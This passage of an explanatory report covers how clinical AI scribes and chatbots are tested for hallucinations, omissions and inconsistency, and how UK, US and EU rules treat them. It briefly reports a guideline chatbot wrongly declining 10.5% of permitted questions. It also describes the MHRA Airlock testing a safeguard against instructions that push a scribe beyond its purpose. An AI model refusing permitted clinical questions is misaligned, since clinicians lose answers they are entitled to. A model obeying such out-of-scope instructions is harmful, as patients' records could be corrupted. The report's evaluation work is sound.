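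Record summaries are harder to check. Software can trace each statement to the record, but the reader hasn't read the record and won't know what the summary left out. Retrieval and a second model both help with clinical advice, but neither can guarantee that a trial's result applies to a particular patient. Clinicians can best judge whether it applies within their own specialty, but many of their questions fall outside it.

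The case against clinical use is strongest for patients who use a chatbot alone, because no clinician sees the answer and the model receives only what the patient chose to type. Making the model decline to answer more often would prevent some false reassurance, but the patient who has ten days of alprazolam could then be left without a plan. Designers can still make the chatbot ask about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned and direct urgent cases to care, though whether those changes work depends on what patients then do.

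## Methods for finding the failures before deployment

A developer who rewrites an AI scribe's prompt needs to know whether the new drafts contain fewer errors, and before the tool writes in a patient's record, the hospital needs to know how many errors remain. Clinicians cannot read every output in a large test, so most teams combine some expert review with automatic checks, each of which finds some kinds of failure much better than others.

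### Checking each claim against its source

The most direct check for hallucination splits the output into single statements and looks for evidence for each one in the source. Suppose a draft note reads "Blood pressure 168/94. Ankles swell by evening. Allergic to penicillin." The transcript supports the first two statements but contains nothing about allergies, so the checker flags the third. The checker is usually a language model that tests whether one text follows from another.

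The scribe company Tortus AI describes such a system in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The MHRA (Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency) regulates medical devices in the UK, and the AI Airlock is its programme for exploring regulatory problems with developers. Tortus's software splits each note into chunks and compares each chunk with the transcript. For monitoring, GPT-5.2 then judges whether an unsupported chunk could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. In one mock consultation, it flagged an invented statement that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos, because a doctor who believed it might not consider work-related lung disease.

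Checkers of this kind can agree closely with clinicians. Fox and colleagues cite a benchmark by Chung and colleagues in which the best set-up, which had access to the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. But agreement can be high just because most statements are true. If 5% of statements are false, a checker that approves everything will be right 95% of the time and catch no errors. A buyer should therefore ask what share of false statements the checker catches and how often it flags true ones.

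Claim-by-claim checking cannot find omissions, because it checks only the statements in the note. It also passes statements that accurately repeat an error in the source, and a claim broader than the source may pass as a fair paraphrase.

### Semantic entropy and disagreement between answers

A chatbot that answers from memory gives the checker no source to compare with. Testers can instead ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and measure how widely they spread. Semantic entropy is one such measure. Grouping by meaning matters because "start amlodipine 5 mg" and "amlodipine, 5 mg daily" are different texts but the same advice. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

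*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Suppose that ten answers fall into three groups of seven, two and one. Then

*H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is 0 when all ten answers agree and 2.30 when all ten differ. A developer could, for example, set a limit of 0.5 and have the software withhold its answer when the entropy is higher.

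This entropy check cannot detect a consistent error, because ten answers with the same wrong dose have an entropy of 0, just as ten answers with the right dose would.

*Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) tested entropy on seven open models, using ten answers per question. The table's middle column shows the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows how much accuracy rose on the remaining questions when the models declined to answer the half with the least consistent answers.

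| Questions | Detection of wrong answers | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LongHealth (long patient records) | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED (where emergency patients go next) | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

Measuring self-agreement worked best where the models' mistakes varied from one answer to the next. On LongHealth, self-agreement was 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones. On the emergency cases, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79, so disagreement gave little indication that an answer was wrong. Taking a majority vote among the ten answers was even less useful, changing accuracy by only 0.15 points.

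Comparing answers from different companies' models can expose an error that one of them always makes, but not one that they share.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge reads the output, often alongside the source, and gives a verdict or a score. Testers can use it to check almost anything, but different judges may score the same answer very differently. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), five open models scored 2,849 medical answers for seven kinds of harm. Gemma 3 27B's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, were about twice the panel's average. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's scores for false or outdated information were less than half the average.

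The researchers therefore used the median score. If five judges give 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the median is 0.3, but the mean is 0.44, which would cross the study's limit of 0.4 for a critical answer. The median protects against one extreme score but not against a mistake that three judges share. One of the judges, Ministral-14B, had also written all the answers.

A single LLM judge can also score inconsistently. According to the MHRA case studies, NHS England ran the same notes through its summarising tool and LLM judge 500 times. The scores for faithfulness to the notes stayed the same, but those for completeness varied widely. NHS England had not yet calibrated the judge. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that an LLM judge is not a sufficient safeguard on its own.

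Comparisons with human reviewers give mixed results, and the measures differ too much to rank the systems.

| Automatic check | Task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Whether a record supports a statement | 93.2% of statements |
| Bodanki and colleagues | The same, for Epic's summaries | 96.95% of 295 statements |
| Wu and colleagues | Whether advice includes a listed action | 0.80, where 1 is perfect |
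| Fox and colleagues | Whether a scribe's note contains a real error | Clinicians upheld 32 of 33 findings |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | Whether a conclusion overstates the evidence | An annotator upheld 62% of findings |

The last two rows cover only errors that the automatic check reported, so they do not show how many it missed.

### Why omissions are harder to detect

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how many omissions LLM judges miss. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete note and one containing a single known error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered statement in the other 202. For the answer key, they listed the facts in each transcript rather than using clinicians' own notes, because all 98 of the clinicians' notes that they checked differed materially from their transcripts.

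Eight versions of a GPT judge then scored the notes. They gave the flawed note of a pair the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. A Gemini judge showed the same gap.

In practice, a judge assesses a single note rather than comparing two. The best version of the judge that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Versions that answered yes or no to whether a note was complete flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes.

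Omissions are harder for the judge to detect than false statements because the note contains no words to compare with the transcript. To notice that the 79-year-old woman's dizziness is missing, the judge has to go through the whole conversation, decide which facts belong in a note and search the note for each of them. A good note also leaves out much of what people say, so a missing fact is not necessarily an error. Repetition makes the search harder still, because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and a fact could disappear from the examination findings but remain in a passing mention elsewhere.

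Detection of omissions improved when the researchers replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones. In one method, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step grades the facts by importance, and the software then checks the note for each fact and flags any critical one that is missing. The other method puts similar instructions into one long prompt and gives the model room to reason.

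| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Notes with a critical omission flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact list with separate checks | 24.6% | 2.7% | 39.7% |
| One long prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 58.9% |

When each consultation produces one note, the long prompt costs about a tenth as much as the separate checks, but it returns only a score. The separate checks identify the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, so the clinician knows where to look.

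Both methods still miss most omissions. At the rate found in the audit of Scribes A, B and C, 154 of 1,000 notes would leave out something important. The long prompt would flag about 57 of these, miss about 97 and raise just over 50 false alarms. When the note still stated the missing fact in full elsewhere, the long prompt flagged four of 57 such notes and the separate checks flagged none.

The false-alarm rate may also be much higher on real products. The long prompt flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10. Among notes from commercial scribes in which the earlier audit had found no error, only 55.8% scored 10, so this rule would have flagged the other 44%. A hospital would have to reset the cutoff using its own notes.

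Doctors may not share this weakness. In Biro and colleagues' experiment with drafted messages, doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements, though they missed most of both.

### Reworded questions and scope checks

A developer who tests for inconsistency by rewording questions should also repeat the original wording equally often. If answers change in 12% of reworded attempts and 9% of exact repeats, the rewording accounts for only about three of the 12 percentage points.

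Testers should also make changes that ought to alter the advice, such as adding severe kidney disease to a question about a painkiller, because a model that gives the same advice regardless would pass a test that changes only irrelevant details.

A scope check tests for overgeneralisation by comparing the limits of a study with the limits given in its summary. The checker fills in the same short form for the study and the summary.

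| Limit | Trial of drug X | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults aged 50 to 70 with high blood pressure | People with high blood pressure |
| Comparison | Placebo | None given |
| Duration | Four years | None given |
| Result | 3% had a stroke, against 4% | "Prevents strokes" |

Each row shows a limit that the summary dropped or widened, and a reviewer then decides which ones matter. People can do this kind of coding consistently, as the two coders in Peters and Chin-Yee's study did. LLM judges have been less reliable at detecting overstatement, so a person should confirm what they flag.

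### Expert rubrics

A rubric is a written set of criteria for marking an output. It can cover any failure its writers think to include, but rubrics vary greatly in quality. Yang and Ko, in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated models' answers. Panels generally had five members or fewer, and researchers commonly used five-point scales and rubrics they had written themselves. A score of 3 for "completeness" may mean different things to two reviewers, but a question such as "Does the note record dizziness on standing?" leaves much less room for interpretation.

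Written definitions help even when models do the grading. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of clinical details without a rubric, agreement was barely above chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect). With a rubric it was 0.66, though between a different pair of models. Two clinicians used the rubric on separate samples, and their grades matched the existing grades in 25 of 32 cases and never differed by more than one grade.

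For NHS England's rubric, clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary of a hospital stay should answer. A model answers each question from the full notes and again from the summary, and software compares the two answers. If the notes contain an answer and the summary doesn't, the summary scores zero on that question. This method can detect an omission only if one of the questions covers the missing fact.

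| Method | Hallucination | Omission | Overgeneralisation | Inconsistency | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim check | Well | No | Partly | No | Errors already in the source |
| Semantic entropy | Partly | No | No | Well | Errors the model repeats |
| Comparing several models | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Errors the models share |
| LLM judge, open question | Well | Barely | Partly | No | Missing facts |
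| Fact list, then checks | No | Partly | No | No | Facts restated elsewhere in the note |
| Reworded questions | No | No | No | Well | Wrong answers that never change |
| Scope check | No | Missing limits only | Well | No | Whether the wider claim is true |
| Expert rubric | Well | Well | If included | With repeated runs | Whatever the rubric leaves out |

### Private test sets and contamination

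A model can pass a public test because its training data contained the answers, a problem known as contamination. Testers can check for this by giving the model the first half of a question and seeing whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also compare its scores on questions published before and after its training data ends, or change the names and numbers in a question so that a remembered answer becomes wrong. If a model scores 90% on the published questions and 75% on altered ones of equal difficulty, memory probably explains some of the gap. Finding no sign of contamination is weaker evidence than finding one, because a model may have learned from a paraphrase of a question without being able to recite the original.

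Developers can also overfit a system to a test without training it on that test. Fox and colleagues used software that repeatedly rewrote a checker's instructions and kept versions that did better on 20 consultations. Compared with the original, the final version ranked 5.2 percentage points more pairs correctly on those 20 consultations, but did 2.3 points worse on 47 that the software had never used.

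A hospital or regulator can avoid both problems by keeping its test cases private. The MHRA programme report says, in its discussion of AI for diagnostic tests, that a benchmark for regulatory assessment must be independent of the manufacturer's development work. However, testing a product that runs on the supplier's servers sends the supplier every question, so testers need to replace some cases after each round. Outsiders also cannot judge the quality of a secret test, though publishing a few retired cases would help.

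### How many cases a rare error needs

A test that finds no serious errors does not show that their true rate is zero. If each note has a chance *p* of containing a serious error, independently of the others, the chance of finding none in *n* notes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with finding none is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 300 notes that is about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of notes gives a close approximation of this limit. To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 notes with no serious errors, or about 4,700 with one.

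One example from the Airlock's pilot is AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from British guidelines and declines to answer when it finds no relevant information. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that SmartGuideline produced no major hallucinations in 333 tests, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about 0.9%. It also wrongly declined 35 questions (10.5%). GPT-4o wrongly declined none of its 80 questions, but six of its answers (7.5%) contained major hallucinations.

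The rule of three (an upper limit of 3/n when no failures are found in n cases) assumes that the cases are independent, and related cases provide less information. The 1,100 tasks in NOHARM provide about as much information as 120 to 180 independent ones, so finding no failures would leave an upper limit of roughly 1.7% to 2.5%, not 0.3%. An imperfect checker raises the limit further. If it catches only 37% of omissions and finds none in 300 notes, the true rate could still be about 2.7%.

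Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 2,500 affected notes at the US health system whose doctors used scribes in 2.5 million encounters.

### A staged route for a scribe

Testing in stages lets a team find common errors with little effort before patients are exposed to the rare ones. The NHS's *Building on the spirit of exploration* explains that the Airlock starts in a virtual environment with past or simulated data, then moves to clinical settings without affecting care. A hospital testing a scribe could extend this to five stages. In the invented plan below, a serious error is a false or missing allergy, a wrong drug or dose, or a treatment recorded as given when it was not.

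| Stage | What the team does | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Runs the scribe on 300 stored recordings, with consent, and checks every note | One serious error, or more lesser errors than in the clinicians' own notes |
| Simulated consultations | Has actors play 60 difficult cases and runs each recording five times | The scribe makes the same serious error twice |
| Silent running | Lets the scribe draft notes for 3,000 real consultations without showing them to the treating clinicians | Four or more serious errors |
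| Supervised pilot | Gives the drafts to 20 clinicians for three months and has colleagues check samples of signed notes | Harm to a patient, or clinicians miss more than a fifth of planted errors |
| Model update | Repeats the first two stages with some new cases, then runs the new version silently | A serious error that the old version did not make |

The team should set these limits before the first test, when nobody has a reason to excuse a failure. Fox and colleagues found wrong or missing allergies and medicines in 33 of 142 consultations, so at least one of their three scribes would almost certainly have failed the first stage. This stage would also reject some good products, because a scribe with a true serious-error rate of 1 in 1,000 notes has a 26% chance of making at least one such error in 300 notes.

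Suppose a scribe passes the first stage. In the simulated consultations, a doctor suggests a splint and then changes her mind, but the scribe records the splint as fitted in three of the five runs. The team stops the test and the supplier rewrites the prompt. The team then starts testing again with new recordings, because the new prompt could cause other errors and the supplier has seen the old cases.

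The revised scribe reaches silent running and makes two serious errors in 3,000 notes. The team can check for such errors by comparing only the allergies, medicines and treatments in each note with the transcript, which would take 100 hours at two minutes per note. The upper limit on the serious error rate is about 0.2%, so the scribe passes. But both errors occurred in the 200 telephone consultations, a rate of 1% with an upper limit of about 3%. The team therefore leaves telephone consultations out of the pilot until it has tested the scribe on more of them.

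During the pilot, the team mixes practice drafts with planted errors into the clinicians' work and keeps these drafts out of real records. In the first month the clinicians catch 17 of 20 errors, and in the third they catch 11. The scribe has not changed, but the clinicians' review is now a much weaker safeguard against its errors, so the team stops the pilot.

NHS England's results show why model updates need their own testing stage. When its team replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the summaries became more complete and concise but less readable, apparently because the newer model included more information. Changing a few sentences of the prompt also changed the scores. A hospital therefore needs suppliers to announce updates in advance and keep the old version available.

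Routine monitoring may miss a gradual change. NHS England's team added an invented disease to synthetic notes halfway through a four-week period, and none of the scores changed. The summariser could infer the disease from the surrounding symptoms, and the judge had no more information about it than the summariser did. The completeness score fell only when the team removed the symptoms and other context. The team concluded that watching for unusual inputs and collecting users' feedback would work better.

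### What the AI Airlock found

The second phase of the Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products. The team tested one of them, Tortus's scribe, both on mock consultations and silently on real ones. One safeguard was designed to block instructions that would push the scribe beyond its purpose. It worked in the mock tests, where the team had added such instructions to every case, but made no significant difference in real consultations because clinicians rarely typed them. The company's hallucination filter worked in both settings.

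Turning on both safeguards lowered the share of real notes containing material outside the scribe's intended purpose from 39% to 20%. GPT-5.2 judged the notes and counted any with at least one unsupported chunk that could affect any clinical decision, so the measure is close to a count of notes with a potentially important hallucination. In one mock consultation, the note recorded advice to seek help if symptoms worsened, which the clinician had never given. Nearly all of the improvement came from the hallucination filter, which lowered the rate to 17% on its own. Tortus carried out the tests and the analysis itself.

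The MHRA programme report also warns that automation bias can grow over a product's life, and suggests tracking how long clinicians spend on a draft and how much they edit it. Both measures are hard to interpret. Fewer edits, for example, could mean that clinicians are tired or that the drafts have improved. Planting errors in drafts can help to distinguish between these explanations.

### What the rules require

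In Britain, which rules apply to a product depends mainly on what its manufacturer intends it to do. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, explains how this applies to scribes. Software that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Software that drafts letters or suggests codes for conditions someone named aloud is not a device either. A scribe becomes a device if its manufacturer intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests without a clinician's approval.

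An ordinary summarising scribe also counts as a medical device if the company advertises it as a tool that guides diagnosis, even with a disclaimer elsewhere. A hallucinated diagnosis does not by itself make a scribe a device, but the MHRA guidance expects manufacturers to design products that stay within their stated purpose.

Makers of medical devices must monitor their products after launch and report serious incidents. They can generally certify products in Class I, the lowest-risk class, themselves, but an independent approved body must certify those in Class IIa and above. None of these requirements apply to a scribe that is not a medical device. The Next Web reports that 27 scribes are in use in the English NHS without England-wide oversight.

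The NHS can still set conditions as a buyer. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* says suppliers will generally need device registration to join the NHS registry of scribes. *Ambient voice technology regulation*, by the technology industry's trade body techUK, supports the guidance and notes that NHS trusts may make device status a condition of purchase. The Royal College of Physicians objects that responsibility for errors will now fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reports that England's health safety investigator has opened an investigation.

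Britain applies the same test of purpose to chatbots. A chatbot is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, but giving general advice on diet usually does not make it one. Participants in an Airlock workshop placed the boundary near the point where a product starts to explain a person's own test results.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes administrative support software from the definition of a medical device, and this exclusion generally covers scribes that only document. The Act also excludes some decision support for clinicians if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation, but that exclusion does not cover software that advises patients. Whether software counts as a device also depends on the maker's intended use, which gives legal weight to OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or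 treatment. Some states add their own rules. California requires health providers to label AI-generated messages about a patient's care unless a licensed professional has reviewed them.

How the European Union's device regulation treats software also depends on the software's intended purpose. It places most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it. A scribe that only produces documentation generally falls outside the regulation. The EU's AI Act also requires that people be told they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Its stricter requirements for AI in medical devices do not apply yet.

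Participants in the MHRA's February 2025 workshop suggested agreeing on an acceptable hallucination rate before approval and monitoring the rate afterwards. None of these British, American or European rules sets a maximum rate for hallucinations or omissions, so each hospital has to choose its own.
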